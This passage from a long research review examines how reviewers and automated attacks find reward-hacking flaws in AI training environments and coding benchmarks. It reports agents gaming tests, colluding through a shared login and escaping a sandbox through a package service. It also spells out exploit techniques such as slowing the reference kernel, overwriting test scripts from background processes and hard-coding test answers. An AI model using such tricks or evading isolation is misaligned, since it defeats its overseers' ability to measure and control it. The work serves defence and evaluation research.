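However, reading the code wouldn't catch every impossible task, because some become impossible only when infrastructure fails during training. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every problem in such large training runs has an honest solution.

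The exploit involving shared credentials was also foreseeable. OpenAI gave its agents a common login to an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave files there for others to read, and by mid-May they were using the service to exchange requests, without having to exploit any fault. A reviewer who asked where each agent could write, and who else could read it, would have found the opening but might well have thought it harmless. OpenAI believes agents learned to look for partners from training with an official collaboration tool, and nobody could have learned that from the login settings.

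For the July evaluation, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of these might be impossible too, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package service's software. No review of OpenAI's environments would have named it. But a reviewer could have said that the whole sandbox's isolation depended on this one service, because it stood between the agents and the internet. OpenAI has since adopted several independent layers of control, which doesn't require anyone to know which layer will fail.

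Warnings after the start were more specific than any prediction could have been. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The break-in happened in an evaluation, so it isn't an example of something that training found and reinforced, though the habits behind it partly are. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during training and found that unauthorized probing of infrastructure increased over one of the runs that produced the main model involved. Some of that probing had earned reward.

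### The verdicts together

| Case | Setting | Where the flaw was visible | What a reviewer could have named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Training | In the game's scoring | The exploit |
| Evolved radio | Evolutionary search | Reward for noise: in the formula. Radio signals: nowhere | That noise would score, but not its source |
| SWE-bench history | Evaluation | To someone who knew Git | The exploit, and one person named it |
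| Gaia2 judge | Training | Reliance on the judge: in the verifier. The judge's weakness: nowhere | The weak point, but not the text that defeats it |
| Goblins | Training | Nowhere | At most, that some verbal habit would grow |
| Notes to "the reviewer" | Training | In prompts that mentioned a reviewer. Their spread: nowhere | The notes, but not their spread |
| Disclaimers | Training | Probably in the honesty reward | The exploit |
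| Offline sandbox | Experiment | To someone who knew the model service | The exploit |
| OpenAI's impossible tasks | Training | Mostly in instructions and settings | The flaw, but not what agents would do about it |
| OpenAI's shared credentials | Training and evaluation | In the settings | That agents could leave messages for each other |
| OpenAI's unknown software flaw | Evaluation | Nowhere in the environments | That isolation depended on this service |

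In six of the eleven rows, a reviewer with the right knowledge could have named the exploit or the flaw behind it. In four more, she could have named part of the problem or the place where it would arise. In the remaining row, the goblins, she would have had almost nothing to go on.

Reviewers have known for years about exploits in which an agent seeks out an answer that already exists. Agents that read Git history, used the model service to fetch a web page or broke into Hugging Face were all doing this, though the routes have become longer and less familiar. Rogero argues that exploits grow more sophisticated as models become more capable, although the evidence on whether capable models cheat more often is mixed. He cites a web-research test in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers, in two of 18 attempts. A reviewer's knowledge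 of flaw classes therefore seems to stay useful longer than her knowledge of particular routes.

One of the table's two biases is hindsight. People investigated and explained every flaw in it afterwards, and their explanations make the flaws, such as the trick of slowing the reference kernel, look easier to spot than they were. The verdict on the disclaimers is especially open to this objection, because it is easy to think that caveats would score well after reading that they did.

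Reported cases are also a biased sample. Companies write about incidents that are serious, strange or already public, and fix dull ones without reporting them. This probably makes exploits in general look more surprising than they are. But undetected exploits are missing too, and those may be the hardest to foresee. The selection of cases could therefore distort the table in either direction, whereas hindsight makes it too favourable to reviewers.

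A statement by OpenAI helps a little with the selection problem. OpenAI reviewed millions of training and evaluation attempts after the July incident, and it reports that the vast majority of cheating usually involves finding answers on public websites or in version history. A competent reviewer in 2026 would check for both. But the statement is about how often cheating happens rather than how many distinct exploits there are, so a thousand uses of one familiar trick would outweigh a dozen new ones. It also covers only cheating that OpenAI's methods could recognize, partly from what the models wrote in their reasoning.

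### Predictions on record before a run

None of the accounts of these incidents describes a study that compared the results with predictions reviewers had written down before training. Such a study would avoid the problem of hindsight. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) says more generally that "we lack systematic methods to understand when and why hacks emerge".

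Two recorded warnings came close to naming an exploit in advance. ExploitGym said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and the unsolved tasks turned out to be the ones that agents discussed most. This warning correctly identified a flaw but did not predict what agents would do. The Epoch engineer's note did predict behaviour, describing how a model could reach the later history. It was right about the mechanism but wrong about the timing, as agents were known to be using the history about two months later. The note also concerned an evaluation, not a training run.

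Safeguards are also a record of what designers anticipated, because a designer who blocks something must have thought of it first. Layzell blocked mains hum but missed radio signals. SWE-bench's maintainers cut the link to the online repository but missed the copies on the disk. Prime Intellect deleted the Git history and turned off web access but missed the model service. In all three cases, the designers anticipated the general danger but left a related route open.

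Froger and colleagues similarly note that their tests of the Gaia2 verifier "only catch anticipated behaviors". They altered correct sequences of actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, then checked whether the verifier judged them as expected.

Safeguards that worked leave no incident to report, so these examples can't show how often designers guess right. The Epoch note has the opposite problem, since it is one correct prediction, remembered because it came true, and nobody has counted the warnings that didn't. Its author was trying to save disk space and left the later history in place because his images had to match the originals. The maintainers removed that history only after a user caught agents reading it.

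## How environments that people had reviewed fared under attack

Several widely used benchmarks are better evidence of how much reviewers catch than incidents are, because people checked the benchmarks' tasks and researchers then attacked them. These benchmarks are evaluations, but coding agents train on environments built the same way.

### What the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified looked for

SWE-bench Verified was built through human review. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to check 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three experts independently reviewing each one, and kept 500. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that 93 developers took part. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the original tests were often too specific or even unrelated to the issue, and many issue descriptions were too vague. Both flaws can make correct solutions fail, so the reviewers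 were mainly checking whether the benchmark was fair to honest solvers, not whether it was hard to cheat.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 82 of the problems, or 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests accepted only one implementation, and in 18.8 percent they checked for something that wasn't in the description. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't include that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

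OpenAI found that the tests reject right answers, so the 59.4 percent is not evidence that they accept wrong ones. The way OpenAI chose the problems also made overly lenient tests hard to find. If a task's tests accepted almost anything, o3 would probably have passed it every time, and the task would not have been among the 138.

The 2024 reviewers had set out to remove these two kinds of unfair test, but about 75 of the final 500 problems, or 15 percent, still had them. The later reviewers had an advantage because they looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing.

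### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

Rajan looked for the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong patches. He took the first 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and dropped one whose reference solution did not pass in his setup. The remaining 49 come from only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. His first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which it was not supposed to submit. For each task, it could propose up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue.

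Of the attacker's 127 patches, 25 passed, on 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference solution. For the other 11, a second model wrote small programs that ran the patched code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with the reference solution's. On each of the 11, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference solution on at least one input. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, produced such patches on 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs.

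Some of the passing patches plainly cheated. One checked which function had called it and applied the fix only inside two of the tests. Another returned the literal text "memoryview" for any input of that type. But a patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong. In one Django task, the issue reported a problem with an empty list. The patch handled only that case, while the reference handled every kind of empty collection, and someone could reasonably accept either.

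The table gives the rates under looser and stricter definitions. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| What makes a task count | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the attacker's patches passes | 28.6% | 65.3% | 49.0% |
| A passing patch differs from the reference on some input | 22.4% | 57.8% | 32.0% |
| It differs on an input that the issue describes | 8.2% | 21.8% | 10.2% |

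The last row leaves out most harmless differences but also some real cheats, because a patch can handle the issue's own example and fail on everything else. Rajan read all of Sonnet 4's passing patches and judged that 8 tasks, or 16.3 percent, had accepted a real hack. Nobody has read Sonnet 5.5's patches in the same way, so the figure for this stronger attacker is unknown.

The last column is the closest to training because the attacker, like a policy in training, didn't see the reference solution. Without the solution, 28 of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing "exploits" were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see the excerpt. When a fix is only a line or two long, the shortest patch that passes may be the right one. The model may also have memorized the answers. OpenAI got GPT-5.2 to reproduce the fix for one of Rajan's 49 tasks from a short piece of the task's description. Unlike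 a policy in training, though, the attacker could still read the tests and had only three tries.

Rajan also examined 873 patches from agents that nobody had told to cheat. The patches had all passed their tests and so qualified as training data for an open coding model. Of these, 19.4 percent gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the issue described. A reviewing model judged 6.9 percent to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent had followed the issue more closely than the reference did. The tasks came from an automatically generated collection, so the results don't measure human review, but they show how far a count of differences can exceed a count of errors.

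It's harder to tell whether weak tests inflate benchmark scores. Across 134 public submissions, models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap exists because an attacker can hack only tasks that a model can pass at all. After accounting for that and pooling his three runs, Rajan still found a modestly higher pass rate on the hackable tasks (p = 0.014).

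His results show that checking a benchmark for fairness leaves many tasks open to cheating. The 2024 reviewers were looking for unfair tests, so the results don't show that they missed exploits they were trying to find.

### SWE-bench Pro after 404 hours of repair

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. By July, it estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough repair of such a benchmark so far.

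Dan and colleagues first used models to compare each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, and to work out why capable agents had failed. These audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers, each working in a language they write professionally, then judged every flag, spending 404 hours in total, or about two hours per flagged task. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. After a final pass over the whole benchmark, the team had repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642.

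Rajan attacked 100 of these 642 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model made two attempts at each task, one with only an agent's normal view and one in which it could also read the tests. It hacked 23 of the tasks. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 16 to 32 percent. One of its patches was supposed to rewrite search queries but was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two used in the tests.

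Rajan used a stricter standard here than for SWE-bench Verified, counting a hack only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. Another 35 tasks accepted a patch whose correctness his checks couldn't settle, so 23 is probably an undercount. However, models made all the judgements that a patch was wrong, and nobody confirmed them by reading the patches.

The 404 hours of work seem to have achieved little because the engineers were mostly dealing with tasks that rejected correct solutions. Of the 480 tasks they repaired or dropped, 403 had this kind of defect, such as a requirement that appeared only in the tests. Only 34 had tests too weak to reject an incomplete solution. The engineers didn't write new tests, so they dropped 33 of these and added a single check to the other. In one of the dropped tasks, the tests for a new cache covered only error handling, so a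 cache that stored nothing would have passed.

Dan and colleagues sealed off the network, the version history and the grading to prevent cheating, but this doesn't stop a patch that memorizes the test cases. Catching such a patch requires better tests, which the engineers' rules largely kept them from writing. Rajan didn't attack the original version in the same way, so there is no measure of how much the repair reduced hacking.

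The remaining weaknesses could be repaired once they were found. For each of the 23 hacked tasks, Rajan's system produced a test that the reference solution passed and the hack failed. Running such tests is essential because models often write bad ones. In his earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, 61.9 percent of the tests a model wrote to block exploits also rejected the reference solution. In one version of that procedure, a judging model rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

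The same attacker hacked a smaller share of tasks in other recent benchmarks: 9 of 112 in DeepSWE, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science. On the two terminal benchmarks, it succeeded only when it had read the verifier. A rate of 23 percent is therefore not inevitable, but nobody has established how much of the difference is due to better review rather than the kind of task.

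### Thirteen hackable tasks or forty-seven

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a more direct test, because its builders looked for exploits before releasing it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 89 tasks went through human review, an audit assisted by language models, and exploit testing. In the exploit testing, an agent made a single attempt to cheat, according to Zhong and colleagues, and people then read what it had done.

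Three papers with overlapping authors have since reported counts of the hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, as part of the audit that produced *Terminal Wrench*. Bercovich and colleagues found 14 in April 2026, Zhong and colleagues found 13 in June, and Zeng and colleagues found 47 in October. The table separates the older and newer Terminal-Bench collections from SETA, the largest collection in the audit.

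| Paper | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | All Terminal-Bench collections | SETA | Total | Successful exploit attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 14 of 89 | 90 | 241 | 331 | 3,632 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 13 of 89 | 85 | 238 | 323 | 3,632 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 47 of 89 | 171 | 238 | 409 | 3,632 |

Stronger attackers don't explain the jump, because all three papers used the same models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A change in the definition of an exploit doesn't explain it either, because the June and October papers describe the same rules. Both papers also report 4,848 passing attempts, of which 3,632 were exploits.

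Differences in counting do not explain the increase either. The collections overlap, and the October paper counts 1,860 tasks instead of 1,968 because it includes each shared task only once. Removing duplicates lowers a count, and the April figures for the Terminal-Bench collections add up to only 107 even with every duplicate left in. Zeng and colleagues also did not simply restore tasks that a stricter filter had removed. In April, a first round of attacks found at least one exploit in 395 tasks, and a second round confirmed 331 of them. The October total of 409 is larger than both numbers.

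The papers appear to share one set of attacks, but the later one assigns hacks to twice as many Terminal-Bench tasks without explanation. The rise from 13 to 47 is not evidence that attackers improved or that the benchmark got worse.

The higher figure may still be closer to the truth. Zeng and colleagues chose the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks for their separation experiment partly because a model could solve them. In new attacks on the original versions of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the audit's attackers, hacked 37 percent at least once in three attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 hacked 87 percent. These rates are hard to compare with a count over all 89 tasks because of how the 102 were selected, but they suggest that 13 is low.

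In these new attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23 percent of all its attempts, so one attempt per task would on average have exposed 23 percent of the tasks as hackable. Three attempts per task exposed 37 percent. An audit that stopped after one attempt would therefore have missed, on average, more than a third of the tasks that the model hacked within three.

Deliberate attacks are still weak evidence of what agents do when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan replayed 142 passing runs from the public Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, on 22 tasks he had chosen mostly because their tests were thin. Only four of those runs, on two tasks, were wrong.

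Buchanan and colleagues looked for defects of every kind and found 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that needed repair, some with more than one problem. In 57 percent of them, the tests didn't match the instruction. One verifier, for instance, required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction didn't mention. Another 29 percent had problems with the environment, such as too little memory for the reference solution, and 43 percent had broken because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed after the benchmark's release. Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired release, fixed none of the four wrong passes that Rajan found, which again suggests that people who repair unfair tests don't automatically repair lenient ones.

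### A month without new training environments

Outsiders can attack benchmarks because they are small and public, but developers' training environments are larger and private, so the best evidence about them comes from the developers. In August 2026, Anthropic described how its review of environments had fallen behind. The company had noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards only late in training. It then expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training, and a person had to decide on each flagged environment. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could review them.

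In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The owners of environments used the time to test and fix them, and the company rebuilt its review process and required every fixed environment to be certified again before training. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so the share with an exploit was presumably lower.

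These environments were already in production when Anthropic flagged them, and the company says some flawed environments still escape its detection, which supports doubts that review can keep up. Those who think most exploits are foreseeable can answer that Anthropic found the problems as soon as it made time to look, and that it describes a shortage of capacity more than flaws nobody could have understood. Anthropic also now requires rewards and environments to follow a common specification, which can rule out some mistakes without anyone having to spot them. This supports designers who prefer to remove opportunities for exploits.

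Anthropic hasn't published how many flawed environments its reviewers stopped before April, or how many of the flagged ones a policy had exploited, so none of these interpretations can be tested against a catch rate.

In some cases, reviewers dismissed flagged environments as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This counts against the reviewers more directly, because they had been told where to look. They may have been rushed, misunderstood the exploit, or learned to distrust the flags. The engineers who repaired SWE-bench Pro rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks, and the maintainers finally repaired only 57 percent of the tasks flagged by Buchanan and colleagues' automated workflow. If Anthropic's monitors were about as accurate, a reviewer would have been right to dismiss many flags. Anthropic is making flags harder to dismiss and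 trying to make them more precise.

### Why reviewers miss flaws

Controlled experiments on code review can separate some of these explanations, because the experimenters know which flaws the code contains. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

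Every vulnerability was in code that the developers could read, so these misses suggest that a single reader, even an experienced one, will often overlook a visible flaw. Adding readers should help if they overlook different things, but many unfair tests still passed the 2024 review of SWE-bench, which had three readers per problem.

Instructions can greatly affect what reviewers find. *Less is More* (Braz et al., 2022) reports an online experiment with 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Also giving them a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the experimenters had tailored it to the flaws in the code.

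Web vulnerabilities differ from reward exploits, so the factor of eight may not apply to reward exploits. But the result fits the history of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, where reviewers concentrated on unfair tests and attackers later found lenient ones. It also suggests that checklists, such as the one Zhu and colleagues applied to ten benchmarks, may owe some of their success to simply asking people to look for such flaws. If so, a one-line instruction might achieve much of that success.

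Lack of time is the clearest cause in Anthropic's account, and extra staff or fewer new environments would address it. But repairing SWE-bench Pro took two hours per flagged task, and at that rate extra staff would add a lot to the cost of a $200 task.

Some Terminal-Bench tasks broke after release when an outside package or website they depended on changed. More review time would not have revealed these changes in advance, but a reviewer could have noticed the dependencies. Buchanan and colleagues repaired such tasks by removing the dependency where they could and otherwise pinning it to one version, and a reviewer could have asked for either before release.

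## What reading finds that search misses, and the reverse

The flaws that reviewers miss would matter less if automated attacks found every flaw a reader could find, and others too. A developer could skip the reading, let models attack each environment and fix whatever they exploited. Several experiments in 2026 bear on this because some attackers could see the verifier's code and others could not. A blind attacker, one without the code, is in much the same position as a policy in training.

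### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues repair verifiers with a method they call the hacker-fixer loop. Before the loop starts, a model called the solver tries the original task honestly up to four times, and the researchers drop the task if every attempt fails. The loop then runs in rounds of three steps each.

1. A hacker model receives the task with instructions to earn the reward without doing the work. It gets up to three attempts, and each new attempt comes with a summary of the failures before it. If all three fail, the loop ends and the task counts as robust against that hacker.
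2. A fixer model studies the successful attack and the verifier's code, then edits a copy of the verifier to block the exploit. It can also object that the attack was really an honest solution, in which case the verifier stays as it was.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit becomes permanent. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

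The hacker next attacks the repaired verifier, so it has to look for a new exploit. Without the solver, the fixer could block every exploit by rejecting every submission.

Zhong and colleagues tested two additions. One lets the hacker read the verifier's code, and the other lets fixers working on different tasks share their repairs to common code. They ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then attacked the repaired verifiers with two stronger ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

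### Attackers with and without the code

The clearest comparison comes from KernelBench. Zhong and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry out 15 exploits from public reports, in 133 attempts. In another 49 attempts, it had to devise its own. The researchers scored these attacks on a single task, square matrix multiplication, because all the tasks share a verifier.

| Hacker in the loop | Shared fixes | Rounds until the hacker found nothing | Published exploits that still worked | Gemini's own attacks that still worked |
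|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original verifier) | | | 62% | 76% |
| Blind | No | 2 | 52% | 20% |
| Blind | Yes | 5 | 6% | 0% |
| Read the code | No | 8 | 2% | 0% |
| Read the code | Yes | Still finding exploits after 14 | 0% | 0% |

The blind hacker without shared fixes gave up after two rounds, so the loop recorded the verifier as robust even though 52 percent of the published exploits still worked. The repairs did not change Claude Opus 4.7's success rate, which stayed at 44 percent of attempts with published exploits and 61 percent with its own.

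A hundred searches made without the code, with their fixes pooled, did nearly as well as one search by a hacker who had it. This supports the view that enough search can replace reading, at least where many tasks share a verifier. But each row of the table describes only one repaired verifier, so the difference between 6 and 2 percent could easily be due to chance.

Blind attackers missed the trick of slowing the reference kernel in all 49 attempts, though the arithmetic behind it is simple. The score is the reference's time divided by the submission's, so if both take 2 milliseconds, the score is 1. Halving the submission's time raises the score to 2. If the reference is instead delayed by 198 milliseconds, its time rises to 200 milliseconds and the score to 100, although the submission is no faster. The reference still gives the right output, so the submission passes the correctness check.

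The hacker's instructions state the formula, so the blind attackers had that clue. They couldn't see that the reference would be in the same process as their own code, where they could change it. Attackers with the code found the exploit twice, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how many attempts this took, so the two success rates can't be compared. Also, an attacker that has found an easy exploit has no reason to look for a harder one, and about three quarters of the blind attacks on the original matrix task succeeded.

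The researchers had told the attackers with the code to ignore any exploit they would have almost no chance of finding without it. The exploits these attackers found were therefore supposed to be ones a blind attacker could also find, which makes them more relevant to training than, say, overwriting a variable whose name appears only in the verifier.

### Exploits that people proposed

On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues tried eight exploits that human researchers had proposed in public discussions and that no agent had used in the wild. All eight interfere with something that the verifier later runs. In the most successful one, the agent leaves behind a background process that waits for the test script to appear, then overwrites it with a line that records a pass. This worked in 87 percent of attempts on the original tasks and 73 percent after the full loop.

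Across all eight exploits and 77 tasks, the loop reduced the success rate only from 50 to 39 percent. It did much better against attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro invented, cutting their success rate from 39 to 17 percent. Zhong and colleagues say some of the exploits people found require "creative leaps agents currently miss".

A loop with a blind hacker and shared fixes raised the eight exploits' success rate from 43 to 51 percent, not counting solutions that a judging model deemed honest. In this case, sharing fixes did not make up for the hacker's lack of access to the code. Zhong and colleagues think that the blind hacker never tried attacks of this kind, so no fixer had a reason to stop them, and that the fixers' new shell commands gave these attacks more to interfere with.

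How big a leap these exploits require is debatable. Agents in the same group's audit had already replaced `xrandr`, a program that the tests inspect, and replacing the shell that runs the tests is only one step further. In later experiments, moving the verifier into its own container stopped most of these exploits without anyone having to anticipate them.

The repairs lowered the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal-Bench from 76 to 65 percent. In a task that asks the agent to debug a logistic regression, a fixer added a test that compared gradients with those of the reference. The test stopped agents from faking convergence, but it also rejected honest solutions that added regularization, a standard protection against overfitting.

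The damage was far worse at first on KernelBench, where the patched verifier rejected every honest solution by both stronger models. To save time, the researchers had used the reference solution as the solver. That solution never calls `load_inline`, PyTorch's standard function for submitting a custom kernel, so it kept passing after the fixers blocked that function. The researchers then showed the fixer one rejected solution and told it to relax the verifier as little as possible. The relaxed verifier, shown in the table's last row, accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest solutions and 92 percent of Opus's, and still stopped all the test attacks. The task's instructions use `load_inline` in their example, so a person comparing the patches with the instructions would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

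### Weaker models against stronger ones

In their October follow-up, Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier to a separate container, then ran up to 15 rounds of the loop with a hacker that could read the code. They also made the checks on patches stricter. A reviewing model had to agree that a patch didn't weaken the tests or change the task, and every known honest solution had to pass again. A solver then tried the task afresh.

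The small model GPT-5.6-Luna did the repairs on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model attacking blind, succeeded 30 percent of the time with separation alone and 12 percent after the loop. Its honest attempts still passed 91 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent on the original tasks. Weaker models can therefore prepare environments for stronger ones, though not completely. Across three collections, Opus 5 could at first hack 295 tasks, and 201 of these withstood three new attempts each after the repairs.

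Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with a blind hacker. The table shows how often Opus 5's blind attacks succeeded after each number of rounds.

| Rounds | Loop's hacker read the code | Loop's hacker was blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% |
| 5 | 13% | 24% |
| 10 | 13% | 24% |
| 15 | 12% | 26% |

After two rounds, the blind hacker contributed almost nothing more. When Opus 5 could read the code, it succeeded in 91 percent of attempts against the verifiers from the blind loop and 63 percent against those from the other loop.

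The blind version cost $0.54 per task and the version that read the code cost $1.45, both tiny amounts compared with the price of a task. A loop ends early when its hacker runs out of things to try, so the two versions did different amounts of work. Some of the benefit of reading the code may have come from giving the hacker more to try.

The attacker's ability matters too. After 15 rounds with a weaker blind hacker, 26 percent of Opus 5's own blind attacks still succeeded, so it was finding exploits the weaker model had missed. This agrees with Rajan's result from changing attackers on SWE-bench Verified. A weak model with the code can make up only part of that difference. On a KernelBench task that asks for a fast way to compute averages, fixers made the verifier check the output of every timed run. The hacker then computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because the input never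 changed. The next repair supplied fresh input for each run, three more attacks failed, and the loop recorded the task as robust. Opus 5 then moved the calculation to the CPU and gave the GPU only trivial work, so the profiler, which timed the GPU, reported a large speedup.

### Flaws that training left alone

Unlike blind attackers, a policy in training may never try to cheat, even when every task has an exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce reward hacking. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with a verifier that accepts it. Some exploits were as easy as adding a particular comment to the code. The problem descriptions contained disguised hints from which a model could in principle work out each exploit.

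EleutherAI then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of turns, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, they measured hacking by the gap between the scores of the flawed verifiers and a secure one. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of it came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

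The models' failure to exploit problems reflected a lack of inclination more than a lack of ability. EleutherAI next fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found them in about 35 percent of the problems. Without that request, GPT-OSS exploited about 25 percent of the problems and Qwen exploited fewer than 5 percent.

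Anyone who read those verifiers could have found flaws that the models hardly exploited during training. This is good evidence that optimization doesn't find everything, and it fits the search arithmetic, in which the outcome depends on how often the policy initially tries an exploit. But the models were small, the runs were limited by EleutherAI's budget, and the researchers suspect that the result is specific to Qwen 3. Another policy may start with an exploit that these models rarely tried.

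Other experimenters tell the model about exploits instead of waiting for it to find them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains a model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, using a system prompt that hints at exploits such as exiting the program before any test runs. Such experiments show how training affects a model's use of an exploit it already knows about, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would have found the exploit on its own.

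Reading the code doesn't show what a policy tends to do, but a developer can find out by sampling its outputs. *SimHack* (2026) takes a batch of attempts by the untrained policy, estimates how often each prompt leads to a correct answer, a hack or something else, and simulates how training will change those proportions. It uses a few real training runs to learn how the proportions change.

### What turned up only in the attempts

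The best evidence for search comes from *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. Its first lesson is that "the policy is the most thorough auditor". The developers audited the environments before training but still merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run. They write that they first found many classes of flaw through the policy's attempts, not in code review.

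In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler. The developers had foreseen that an agent might memorize the right outputs for the public test programs, so they graded submissions on copies of those programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent got around this by running an existing compiler on all the public programs, storing the outputs, and ignoring names and spacing when looking them up. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289.

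In another environment, the task was to write software that draws three-dimensional graphics. For one function, the expected result was a failure in 93 percent of the visible test cases. The three best submissions earned about 80 percent of their scores from a version of that function that always failed. A reviewer could have predicted this by counting the expected results, much as she could have predicted guessing after seeing a list of answers that were all small whole numbers, but she would have had to look at the data as well as the code.

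A third case would have misled a careful reader. An agent that was supposed to write a database server in Rust wrote a short Rust program that started a Python server. The grader's code included a sandbox meant to prevent this, but only running it revealed that the sandbox failed to start under training conditions and that the grader continued without it.

However, the most common flaw, found in sixty environments, was giving the policy some form of the answer, often in feedback or error messages. Reviewers could have found many of these leaks by reading, so the attempts exposed simple oversights as well as flaws that reading alone can't confirm. *Avalon-M1* doesn't report what the earlier audits caught, so readers can't calculate how much they missed.

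Training does not produce a list of exploits, so the developers still had to read, but they read attempts instead of verifiers. Every one to three days, they searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 attempts for suspicious commands and for clusters of identical scores. In one environment, 53 of 225 attempts got identical scores because they had printed "error" for every input. The developers also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what they did.

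*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's account of how it trained its language models, has examples in both directions. Before the main run, an attacking agent found many exploits that the developers hadn't seen in earlier training. They repaired the environments and repeated the attack until the agent could no longer hack any of them. They still audited the training run because they thought a changing policy might find shortcuts that the attacker had missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts, but each step had about 25,000 attempts, so there could still be several hundred hacks per step.

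Few developers record how they found each flaw. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run an online shop, lists seven exploits that its builders found by auditing 756 attempts and inspecting the code. It reports how often agents had benefited from three of them, but gives no count for the other four. In one of those four, a shopkeeper adds an out-of-stock size at a low price to make the whole product look cheap. The builders may have found these four by inspecting the code, but the list doesn't record which method found them.

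### When the readers are models

Zheng and colleagues measured how much of agents' exploits a reader could recover from the task files alone. They took exploits from real runs and broke each one into the weaknesses it used. They then had two systems read the same task files five times each. BenchJack was limited to reading, while BenchShield, their own tool, traces how an agent's actions could affect the score.

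| Benchmark | All the kinds of weakness: BenchJack | All the kinds of weakness: BenchShield | Exact channel: BenchJack | Exact channel: BenchShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% | 56% | 78% |
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% | 27% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% | 16% | 43% |

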